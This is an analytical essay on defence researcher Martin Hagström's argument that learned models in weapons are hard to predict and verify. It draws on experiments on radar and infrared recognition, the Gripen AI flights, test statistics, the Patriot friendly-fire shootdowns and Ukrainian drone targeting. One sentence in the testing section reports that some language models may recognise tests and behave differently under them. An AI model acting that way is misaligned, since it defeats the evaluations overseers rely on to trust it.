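# Martin Hagström on machine learning's brittleness, data needs and verification in military systems

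## Hagström's engineering argument about learned weapons

Martin Hagström is a Swedish defence researcher who writes about automation in weapons. His central argument concerns machine learning, a family of statistical methods that build a model from data instead of from equations written by engineers. Machine learning is behind most of the recent progress in artificial intelligence, and armed forces would like to use it in their weapons. Hagström objects on the practical ground that the user of a weapon has to be able to foresee what it will do. In a learned system, the weapon's behaviour depends on a model built by machine learning. This makes it hard for the user to foresee what the weapon will do, and harder still to prove that the user can.

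Hagström works at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), which is under Sweden's Ministry of Defence. Navy Leaders' speaker biography, *Martin Hagstrom*, lists him as deputy research director and programme manager for unmanned vehicles and autonomous systems, responsible for supporting the Armed Forces' research planning. His background is in navigation and control, the engineering that keeps aircraft and missiles on course, and he has also worked on law and regulation. He peer-reviewed *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He was also a member of the working group for FRND's *Dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (2020), a report on lethal autonomous weapons for a Swedish delegation on international law and disarmament.

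Hagström's own texts on the subject are few and short. A three-page paper appeared in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross held in March of that year. Two months before that report, in June, he published an essay for Swedish readers, Hagström's *Mördarrobotar eller vapen som kan fatta etiska beslut* (2016), roughly "killer robots or weapons that can make ethical decisions". The fullest version is chapter 4 of Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). That SIPRI volume is about nuclear weapons and strategic stability, but Hagström's seven pages deal with military systems in general, and the views in them are his and not SIPRI's. The latest text is a set of slides for a naval technology conference in February 2025, Hagström's *On the challenges of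 research* (2025). He reports no experiments of his own in any of these texts and argues from engineering principle, so his case depends heavily on that principle.

### How an autonomous system works

Hagström calls a system autonomous if it performs a task without human intervention, and he sees no technical difference between autonomous and automatic systems. In his ICRC paper, he wrote that people use "automatic" for single functions and familiar technology, and "autonomous" for new technology and for many automatic functions joined together. On this view, autonomous weapons are more than a century old, since the aerial torpedoes of the First World War flew entirely on their own after launch. In the Swedish essay, Hagström concluded from this that a technical definition of lethal autonomous weapons is probably unworkable and that nobody can ban the development of AI. His doubts about machine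 learning do not come from a wish to outlaw such weapons.

The 2019 chapter in Boulanin's volume contains a diagram of a generic autonomous system, which is easiest to understand through the example of an aircraft autopilot. Sensors measure physical conditions such as air pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields. A computer uses the readings to work out the aircraft's state, such as its velocity, altitude and direction. To do this it needs a mathematical model of the aircraft and its surroundings, which describes the forces from air, propulsion and gravity and relates actions to reactions. For example, turning the elevator up makes the aircraft climb, and turning the rudder swings it left or right. A "decision" calculator uses the model to compute a command that will bring the aircraft back to its course, and actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces, carry it out. The aircraft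 responds, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats. Hagström applies the same scheme to weapons and to decision-support systems, software that analyses data and proposes actions to a person who decides.

Hagström deliberately puts "decision" in quotation marks. Words such as "learning", "autonomy" and "decision" mean one thing for people and another for machines, and he thinks much of the confusion in the debate about autonomous weapons starts there. What looks like a machine's judgement is the result of a calculation on a quantified description of the world. The Swedish essay contains a plea to drop the human words altogether, though Hagström himself uses one in the Red Cross paper, where the autopilot has to "understand" the aircraft, again in quotation marks. His point about language has had some influence at FOI. Eklund makes it in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon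 Systems*, an FOI report on the law, and cites a 2016 memo that Hagström edited, *Autonom våldsutövning – hot eller möjligheter* ("Autonomous use of force: threat or opportunities"). Eklund adds that machines compute with functions programmed by humans. That is true of the autopilot but much less true of machine learning, where people program the fitting method and the data determine the rest.

Everything else in the argument hangs on the model. Hagström calls the range of conditions that a model describes, and in which the system is meant to act, its design space. He writes no equations, but the idea goes easily into the notation of control engineering:

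next state = f(state, command, disturbance)

Here f is the model, the command is the setting of the control surfaces, and the disturbance is whatever the environment adds, such as a gust. Engineers can't predict each gust, but they know roughly how strong gusts get, and they build the autopilot to hold its course in any gust within that range. When they say that an autonomous system can handle "unexpected" events, they mean events of a kind the model includes, though their details are unknown. The builder of a self-driving car, for example, anticipates that roads turn without knowing where each one will.

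If ice changes the shape of the wing beyond anything that f describes, the autopilot keeps computing commands suited to an aircraft with a clean wing. Those commands may work or may make matters worse, and nobody can use the model to find out which, since it does not describe the iced wing. This is why Hagström writes in the ICRC paper that a system's response outside the design space is "unpredictable by definition".

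Models written as equations and learned models both have a design space, so the argument so far does not count against machine learning in particular. Hagström describes the first kind as explicit, resting on known physical laws, and the second as implicit. A program fits f to recorded examples, and the result is often a black box, a model that works without people understanding in detail how it reaches its outputs. This difference matters for a reason he does not spell out. An engineer who writes an equation for lift knows what it assumes and can put "no ice" in the manual. A learned model's limits lie where its training examples ran out, and nobody has recorded where that is.

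### The case against learned models in weapons

Hagström begins the 2019 chapter's discussion of machine learning by granting that statistical methods solved the long-standing problems of image and speech recognition. Machine learning suits such tasks because they have plenty of data but no concise model. Nobody can write an equation for what a lorry looks like, for example. In flight, engineers understand the aerodynamic forces on an aircraft well enough to put them in equations, and he observes that machine learning has proved less useful there than explicit modelling.

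A new weapon often fails the second condition. Large collections of images and translations already exist, and engineers can collect driving data by having people drive cars while sensors record. (In 2019 Hagström still considered autonomous driving among other road users a research problem. Driverless taxis have since entered commercial service in city traffic, which fits his view of where learning does well.) But there are no records of a weapon that does not yet exist, and realistic measurements are difficult to make because nobody can stage a war to collect them. Hagström calls such problems data-thin.

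Hagström's best point in the chapter concerns simulation, the obvious remedy for a shortage of data. Simulated data can only contain what the simulation models. If the programmers gave the simulated enemy three kinds of decoy, the training data will contain nothing about a fourth, however many times the simulation is run. This limit does no harm in go, which he mentions at the start of the chapter, because the rules describe the whole game and a program that plays against itself produces data with nothing missing. No such rules describe war. Hagström does allow an exception, writing that learning might not be a solution for problems with little data "except when the application is not sensitive to this limitation". He does not say which applications those are, and this matters because a simulation of a missile's flight may be nearly as complete as the rules of go, but a simulation of an enemy's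 tricks never will be.

Hagström's next concern is verification, which means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its stated requirements. Weapons, like aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, are safety-critical systems, meaning that a malfunction can injure or kill. Developers of such systems work conservatively. They test at length, and they need certification, an authority's formal acceptance that the system is safe enough for a stated use, before anyone fields the system. Black-box models fit badly into this process. Hagström says little about why, but the usual explanation concerns how far engineers can generalise from test results. If an engineer tests a conventional autopilot at two wind speeds, the equations give good reason to expect similar behaviour at the speeds in between. With a learned model the reason is weaker, because nobody can inspect the rule that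 connects the two results. More of the assurance therefore has to come from testing, which cannot cover every condition.

Hagström offered this as the likely reason why machine learning was not yet common in fielded weapons in 2019, but he gives little support for it. His reference for the black-box problem is a post on a technology company's blog, and he names no weapon programme that tried machine learning and abandoned it at the verification stage. Other explanations, such as slow arms procurement, would also fit.

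The last part of Hagström's argument is that a weapon's behaviour must be predictable to its commander but not to the opponent. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires a commander to direct force at lawful targets and to take precautions, and a commander can do neither without knowing how the weapon will behave after launch. Human control, in the sense of people's ability to foresee, limit and answer for a weapon's effects, may lie largely in what they do before they use it. An opponent who can predict the weapon's behaviour will deceive it. Hagström adds that a system too complex for its owner to prove predictable is also too complex for the owner to prove free of exploitable behaviour.

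A weapon can be predictable to its owner and unpredictable to an opponent because only the owner has the design documents and test records, although Hagström comes close to presenting the two requirements as contradictory. A learned model reduces this advantage. The owner no longer has a design that people can read and has to learn about the weapon largely by watching what it does, which is also how the opponent learns about it. An engineer who wrote the preceding chapter of Boulanin's volume found the same tension between safety and the need to defeat adversaries, called it a partial conflict of goals, and left it for policymakers to settle.

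### How much follows

Hagström lists several military uses that suit machine learning: recognising targets in images, detecting anomalies (learning what normal data look like and flagging what differs), sifting the constant stream of pictures from surveillance drones, and decision support. About weapons he concludes only that it is "not obvious" that the methods will be useful in them. This places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a learned model in a weapon. They have to show that it meets the requirements, and success at go or translation does not show this.

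The list is slightly at odds with the conclusion. Target recognition may be an image-recognition problem, as Hagström says, but in a weapon that selects its own targets it also determines what gets hit. Data can also be scarce. There are many pictures of ordinary lorries but very few of a vehicle that the enemy first deployed last week, under camouflage netting. Decision support raises a similar worry, since his own scheme, including the design space, applies to it too. It differs in having a person between the output and the effect, but how much protection that person gives depends on human behaviour, which can't be determined from a diagram of the system.

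Hagström's phrase "unpredictable by definition" is weaker than it sounds. The design space is, by definition, what the model describes, so the model is no guide to anything outside it. The user therefore has no guarantee of how a weapon will respond there. But this does not mean that a weapon will often be outside the design space or that it will behave badly when it is, and Hagström says the response might be good or bad. A weapon that did well in ninety-nine unfamiliar situations out of a hundred would still be unpredictable in his sense.

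The executive summary of Boulanin's volume, which Hagström did not write, makes a bolder claim than his chapter does. It calls learned systems "brittle", meaning that they may fail spectacularly in conditions only slightly different from those of their training. This is a claim about how sharply performance drops outside the training conditions, and measurement can show whether it is true. Hagström's chapter contains neither the word nor the claim. Readers who confuse the summary's claim with his argument will credit him with a prediction he did not make, or will think his argument fails if some learned system copes well with a change of scene.

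People also face situations they weren't trained for. According to the ICRC summary of the 2016 meeting, one speaker cited the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had a split second to tell civilians from combatants. The speaker said it might never be possible to predict how a machine would handle that, but that a machine could also wait longer than a soldier for signs of hostility before firing. Armies deploy soldiers even though nobody can guarantee what a frightened nineteen-year-old will do, so the lack of a guarantee isn't enough to rule out a weapon.

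One can reply that officers have long experience of how soldiers behave under strain, and armies have built training and discipline around it, whereas experience with learned systems is short. A soldier who does not understand a situation can stop and ask, while a program keeps running unless engineers have built in a check that works in conditions they did not foresee. All copies of a program will also make the same mistake. These replies seem fair to me, but they all compare machines with people, so they need evidence of how each actually performs, which Hagström's definition cannot supply.

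Hagström no longer demands that autonomous weapons be perfectly predictable. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) reports his talk at a SIPRI event in Geneva on the legal reviews that states must carry out before they adopt a new weapon. He said there that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons, and asked instead for extensive testing and competent operators. He also dismissed "AI" and "autonomy" as buzzwords. He offers no figure or rule for how much predictability is enough.

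Lt Col. Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College offered a rule at the same 2016 meeting where Hagström spoke. According to the ICRC report, Schuller held that not every aspect of a weapon has to be predictable, but people must be able to predict, to a reasonable standard, that it will comply with the law of armed conflict. Designers may use machine learning freely in functions that have no bearing on that compliance. This would confine Hagström's worry to a few critical functions, but it is hard to tell which functions those are. Another speaker described a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack and complete freedom to choose its route, which seems harmless until the robot drives through a village.

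### The argument in 2025

The slides for the NavyTech conference, six years after the chapter, contain no mention of machine learning. They keep the idea of a design space but don't use the term. Hagström told the naval audience that automation is generic from an engineering point of view and "very context specific from an application point of view". The same mathematics can steer a car or a submarine, but the model of the surroundings has to be made anew for each application.

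His example is transport. Rail has turned out to be very difficult to automate safely, and aircraft the least difficult. The control problem alone would suggest the opposite order, because a train is trivial to control in its one dimension, while a car moves in two and an aircraft in three. The slides give no reason for the result, but presumably it is the surroundings. Railways have level crossings, fallen trees and trespassers, while the sky is mostly empty and closely supervised. Driverless metros, which run on tracks closed to everyone else, fit that explanation. If it is right, the rail case is good support for the idea that the hard part of automation is describing the environment. It is better support than anything in the 2019 chapter, because engineers' first expectations proved wrong in practice.

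Hagström makes the same point about underwater vehicles, which are closer to his own work. When people tell him that the technology already exists, he answers that solutions depend on context. A vehicle that works off a deep-water coast may not work among the rocks and islands of the Swedish and Finnish archipelagos, and fishing nets, which are hard to detect, are fatal to smaller vehicles. Safety standards also depend on context. They have developed differently for the software that controls aircraft and the software that controls air traffic, so approval in one domain does not automatically carry over to another.

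Hagström advises researchers to run experiments, "not only demonstrations", and to share their experimental data. In a demonstration, engineers show that a vehicle works in conditions they chose because they expected it to work. In an experiment, they vary the conditions, including ones where they expect trouble, and record where the vehicle stops working. Experiments are the main way to find where a learned system's design space ends, because nobody wrote down its limits.

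## What experiments show about data, unfamiliar conditions and testing

Since Hagström wrote his chapter, other researchers have measured how learned systems perform with little data and in conditions that differ from their training. Most of the work described here dates from 2025 and 2026. It supports his worry about unfamiliar conditions more strongly than his worry about scarce data, a problem engineers have found several ways to reduce.

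### Scarce data

Lauri Vasankari, a former Finnish naval officer, argues in *War Machine Learning* (2026) that the main constraint on military AI is the "data ecosystem", meaning the data and everything needed to collect, label, store and share them. The work is a University of Turku doctoral dissertation that draws together six publications.

One of its experiments concerns mine hunting in the Baltic, which is close to Hagström's own work on underwater vehicles. The Finnish Navy supplied 1,299 sonar images of the seabed, and Vasankari and three co-authors trained models to sort them into mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks. Because they had few images, they started from networks already trained on other pictures and added altered copies of the sonar images. They also combined several models by weighting their outputs. On an easier version of the task that merged mines with mine-like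 objects, the best combination classified 73.29% of images correctly.

Vasankari attributes the modest score to the small and difficult dataset, and notes that studies with cleaner or synthetic data report higher scores. That is plausible, but the team did not repeat the experiment with more or better images, so it is unclear how much of the problem was a shortage of data and how much was the difficulty of telling a mine from a rock on a cluttered seabed.

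A second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to find naval tactics. Two sides of three ships fought on a simulated Baltic of 100 by 100 cells, each about 2.7 nautical miles across. One algorithm learned to charge straight at the enemy. Its side won 33.9% of the runs, lost 11.7% and drew the rest. Another algorithm learned to hide some ships among the islands and send others towards open water to track the enemy, which resembles established doctrine for coastal waters. Both results hold only for the simulated Baltic.

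Vasankari also joined researchers from several NATO countries in reviewing reinforcement learning for military decision support. They found 20 applications in the public literature since 2000. Nearly all ran in purpose-built simulators, and none had been deployed. This fits Hagström's impression that armed forces had been slow to adopt machine learning, but it is weak evidence about what they use because the review left out secret work and programs that act without advising a person.

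In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) studied how much a shortage of real data matters by varying the training data and keeping the task fixed. The researchers, from the Estonian company Marduk Technologies and the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, trained detectors to find small drones from the ground. They used 20,000 synthetic images, 100 real ones, or the synthetic images followed by the real ones, and tested every detector on 3,000 real images. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the drones, raises fewer false alarms and locates each drone more accurately.

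The best type of detector that Liiv and colleagues tested scored 46 out of 100 when trained on 20,000 synthetic images alone, 70 with a hundred real images alone, and 71 with both. The synthetic drones glowed evenly, whereas real drones heat up unevenly and real sensors process the image in their own ways. An older type of detector did better with synthetic images than with real ones, scoring 29 with the synthetic images alone, 1 with the real images alone, and 36 with both. The researchers ran each configuration once, so the gap between 70 and 71 may be chance, but the gap between 46 and 70 is too large to dismiss.

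These numbers weaken any claim that learning needs huge collections of data for each new task. All the detectors had already trained on a large set of everyday photographs, and after that a hundred examples helped a lot. But someone still had to take those hundred pictures with a thermal camera, and the problems Hagström describes as having little data include some where nobody can collect examples.

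### Unfamiliar scenes, angles and sensors

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) found that a network trained to recognise vehicles in radar images was much less accurate in unfamiliar scenes. The study used synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. Shaya trained the network on 40 types of civilian vehicle standing on sandstone or bare soil. It correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%.

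Accuracy fell in the new scenes partly because the network had learned to use the ground around the vehicle. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the backgrounds alone, it was still right for 75.6% of images from the training scenes, but for only 6.9% from the new ones. Hiding the background instead raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%. The background can't explain the whole drop, though, since a network shown little except vehicles still fell from 94.7% accuracy in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones.

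The same test casts doubt on the field's best-known benchmark, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles on which networks score about 99%. Shaya's network still scored 73.3% with the vehicle blanked out.

Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar looks down at the ground, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at one angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Their average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Unlike a move from bare soil to a city, 15 degrees is not a large change, so these results are good evidence that the summary of the SIPRI volume is right to use the word "brittle".

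The most worrying result for a weapon came from gaps in the training data. Shaya trained a network on images of thirty vehicle types at both a shallow angle and a steep one 45 degrees away, and of ten other types at the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, the network recognised those ten types 9.0% of the time, worse than the 22.4% it achieved when trained without steep images of any vehicle. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other thirty types, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those thirty types. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, and the network could not answer "unknown".

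Software can guard against this failure. The radar's angle is always known, so a program can compare it with the angles in the training library and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This gives the learned system a documented limit, like one in an engineering manual. The same check is harder to apply to backgrounds, because there is no equally simple measure of how much a factory yard differs from bare soil.

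Many engineers hope that broad pretraining will help. In this approach, a network learns from a large and varied collection of images before it learns the task at hand. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, tested this at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on the same change of scene. A network pretrained on web photographs reached 24.3% at best. Further pretraining on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other sources raised this to 27.1%. Adding 68,000 unlabelled images from the benchmark itself raised it to 47.6%.

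The jump to the last figure is better evidence for the value of having pictures from the place in question than for that of broad pretraining. The benchmark's tests divide up one pool of images, so the 68,000 images almost certainly included many pictures of the test scenes, and probably many of the test images themselves, without their labels. Inkawhich similarly concludes that "data is gold, even if it's unlabeled".

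Some changes reduce accuracy less. On the older set of ten military vehicles, Inkawhich's network scored 99.9% when the radar's elevation differed by 2 degrees between training and test, and 95.7% when it differed by 13. Ten military vehicles may be easier to tell apart than forty civilian ones, and some of the score may come from the shared background that Shaya found.

Results for infrared are more moderate. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector at TNO on infrared pictures from three drone datasets and tested it on two others, Kust4K and VTUAV. The Kust4K pictures resembled the training data, but the VTUAV pictures were taken by a drone flying much lower. The team then tried to make up for the missing infrared pictures by converting colour pictures from the new datasets, either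 to plain greyscale or to synthetic infrared with an image generator. The scores are again mean average precision on a scale to 100.

| Training data | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared from the three original datasets | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| The same, plus greyscale pictures from the new dataset | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| The same, plus greyscale and synthetic infrared | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| The original infrared, plus real infrared from the new dataset | 67.5 | 52.3 |

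The detector's score fell from 63.3 on its original datasets to 25.6 on VTUAV. Even with real infrared pictures from VTUAV it reached only 52.3, so part of the fall came from harder pictures rather than unfamiliarity. Greyscale and synthetic infrared together recovered about 70% of the gain from real infrared on Kust4K, and about 55% on VTUAV. One image generator made the results worse because it shifted the vehicles slightly, so the labels no longer matched their positions.

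The remedy also depended on colour pictures from the new setting. An army can therefore use it after flying ordinary cameras over an area, but not when it meets an unfamiliar place or vehicle for the first time.

### A fighter agent trained in simulation

The best evidence against a strong reading of Hagström comes from his own country, Sweden. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a machine-learning program from the German defence company Helsing, fly its Gripen E fighter. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the work. Long-range air combat provides little data to learn from, because few such fights have taken place and fewer have left usable records.

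Helsing therefore trained Centaur without them. Sprenger (2025) reported that engineers let the agent compete against itself in a Gripen simulator, where it gained the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's experience by the company's count. ZME Science gives a different company figure, a million flight hours in 72 hours. Both figures measure how much the agent practised, not how varied its simulated opponents were.

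According to Helsing (2025), the flights took place over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time. ZME Science reported that the safety pilot did not have to intervene. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights. On the third, Centaur manoeuvred against a Gripen D with a human crew and signalled to its own pilot when to fire simulated weapons. The team varied the starting distance, speeds and angle of approach, and in some runs switched off the data the fighter received from outside. By Hagström's 2025 standard, this was partly an experiment as well as a demonstration, because the team deliberately made conditions harder.

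Saab has since built its own agents. In *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*, Sällström (2026) reported in November that these agents had also controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios. Saab expects such agents to help pilots with tactical decisions or to steer uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside the pilots.

The flights show that a program trained in simulation can control a real fighter, with real sensors and a human opponent, at least some of the time. This contradicts any reading of Hagström in which learning always fails without combat data. But the flights may fall under the exception Hagström allowed, since Saab knows precisely how a Gripen flies and can simulate it well.

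The enemy is harder to simulate, but Centaur's opponent was another Gripen, whose performance Saab also knows. Neither Helsing nor TWZ mentions jamming or decoys. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur, but its announcement does not support this by reporting how many engagements there were or who won them.

### How many trials are enough

A worked example, which is an illustration and not Hagström's, gives an idea of how much testing a weapon would need. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to push this chance down to 5%:

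n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. At the same confidence level, three flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%. Each Gripen flight may have included several engagements, but these shared an aircraft, a crew and a day's weather, so they would not count as fully independent trials.

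The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester repeats each of 30 situations 100 times, and the system either always copes with a given situation or always fails in it. The 3,000 trials then provide only as much evidence as 30, which is too little to rule out a failure rate of 9%. The problem is common in image recognition. Shaya warns that radar pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so thousands of pictures may contain far fewer independent cases.

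The trials must also represent the conditions of use, which is the harder requirement to meet. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on about 2,000 held-out images from its training scenes, but only 22.8% in new scenes. By the usual statistics, the first figure is accurate to within a percentage point. Testing on more images from the same scenes would have narrowed that margin without revealing the drop. In war the problem is worse, because an opponent who finds a condition in which the weapon fails will try to create it as often as possible.

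Simulation makes 3,000 trials cheap, but the result then holds only for the simulated conditions. Updates also add to the cost. Vasankari notes that new data and changes to a model undermine earlier assurance, so testers have to evaluate the system again. But Helsing's vice president for AI told reporters that being able to change and update Centaur's model was one of its key successes. Both are right, and a buyer who wants frequent updates will have to pay for the repeated testing they require.

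Some recent general-purpose language models show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results will not carry over to real use, however many trials the tester runs. This could matter for decision-support software built on a language model, but it does not apply to the radar and infrared networks above, which only turn an image into labels.

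### What a proof covers

Mathematical proof can avoid some of the limits of testing because it covers every case in a stated range, not just a sample. The property researchers most often try to prove about a neural network is local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an input x if changing each number in x by at most a set amount ε never changes the output, so that N(x′) = N(x) for every such altered input x′.

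To illustrate the method, suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and reports a vehicle whenever 2a − b is above zero. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 the result is 0.8, so the network reports a vehicle. If each input may shift by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still above zero, so no shift within that limit can change the answer. If each input may shift by up to 0.3, the lowest possible result is −0.1, so the answer is no longer guaranteed.

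A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, does the same calculation through the many layers of a real network. The calculated ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the verifier often has to split the problem into a great many cases and may run out of time before it finds an answer.

Verifiers can also prove more useful properties when the inputs are few and have a clear physical meaning. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used a verifier called Reluplex on small experimental networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. One rule was that a network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The researchers could define this rule in terms of distance, direction and speed, and check it over a whole region of situations. Later verifiers can handle much larger image networks, but they mostly check the effects of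 very small changes to the pixels.

A proof of that kind covers much less than a weapon's user would want. Turning a lorry by 15 degrees, or parking it in front of a factory, changes most of the pixels by far more than ε. A verifier may also well prove that a network's answer is stable when the network identifies vehicles by the ground underneath them, and so can be wrong. The user wants proof that the network recognises lorries, but no verifier can check that without a formula stating what it means.

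Civil aviation, one of Hagström's examples of conservative engineering, has been cautious about machine learning. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency covered learned systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. The agency also assumed that a system stops learning before it enters service. Military developers have less guidance. Vasankari points out that the EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and that developers of military AI have to adapt their testing and verification methods from civil standards. Vasankari adds that the training data are in effect part of a learned system's specification, so developers have to test and document the data as well as the model.

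## What deployed weapons show about reliability and human control

Armed forces have used automated weapons for decades without proof that the weapons will behave correctly everywhere. They rely instead on rules about where, when and how a crew may switch the automation on. Hagström's main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles.

### Control before the weapon fires

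A Phalanx mount carries a radar that tracks targets and a computer that calculates their position, aims the gun and fires it. Navies intend crews to use it in automatic mode because people react too slowly. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice it, decide it was hostile, aim and fire.

In his chapter of Boulanin's volume, Hagström writes that safe use requires an area free of anything the gun could mistake for an enemy target, so the crew follows elaborate procedures before switching it on. He regards those procedures as the human control. The crew can't predict each shot, but it can make sure the gun operates within the conditions it was designed for.

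A speaker at the 2016 ICRC meeting described a land-based example, C-RAM, which defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where the weapon may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves in the air. The commander decides when to activate the system and can stop it at any time. One speaker said that nobody had reported any harm to bystanders in 11 years. That is encouraging, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how often the system fired.

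FRND's 2020 report compares autonomous weapons with artillery. Hagström belonged to the working group behind it, but the group's chair, Christer Ahlström, is solely responsible for the text. When artillery was new, people thought that firing blind violated the ethics of war. A shell can fly for more than a minute, and nobody controls it during that time. Armies made artillery acceptable by developing ways to identify and locate the target and estimate the effects before firing. With homing missiles, too, an operator chooses the target. The missile then searches for it near the expected position and destroys itself if it can't find it.

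The comparison works less well for loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy, which Ahlström also describes. A Harpy can circle for hours, searching for enemy air-defence radars to attack. The operator chooses an area and a type of target, but not the particular radar, and the operator's knowledge of the area at launch becomes less reliable with every hour. Operators therefore have the most control beforehand when the weapon acts soon afterwards and in a small space, as the Phalanx does.

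### The Patriot shootdowns

Hagström also warns in the chapter that human control may fail even when people exercise it, because they may not understand what a heavily automated system is doing. He cites John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) on fatal accidents of this kind. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

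Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only when an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies supported the view that Patriot's software was too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The first instructions to crews ruled out automatic mode, but the Army came to trust it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

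On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

After the first accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, taking the launchers off standby let the first available one fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

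The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that batteries had weak links to other air-defence units. It also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, on the grounds that he should have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

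The Board's figures also show why a very low error rate can still be too high. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. By the formula for failure-free trials, a tester would need about 60,000 of them to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that. Yet Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The share was this high because there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

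Engineers wrote Patriot's rules rather than having the system learn them from data, and it was still brittle, so the case concerns complex automation in general. It supports Hagström's warning about systems that their users don't understand. But it weakens the contrast between explicit and learned models, because readable rules neither prevented the accidents nor made it possible to explain them fully afterwards. The Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

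Restricting the automation also made it harder for Patriot to stop missiles. The Board judged that Patriot had certainly stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. After the second accident, the Air Force required its specific authorisation for every shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came, so the new rule was never tested against one.

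### Learned targeting in Ukraine

Hagström's 2019 statement that machine learning was "not yet commonly used" in weapon systems is out of date for attack drones. According to the website Trench Art, AI targeting became widespread on Ukraine's short-range explosive quadcopters in 2025 and spread to its medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

The software mostly does a narrow job. The drone stores an image of the target and locks on to it, even if the target moves, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* reports that the software then takes over for the last few hundred metres and can complete the attack even when jamming cuts the radio link. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist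 yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. When a pilot chooses the target and the software only follows it, the drone resembles a homing missile, and the pilot exercises control shortly before impact.

According to Ukraine's ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), long-range drones navigate where satellite navigation fails by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures. On the final approach, their software analyses live video to identify military equipment. If that software determines what the drone hits, its mistakes matter more than those of a tracker following a vehicle chosen by a pilot.

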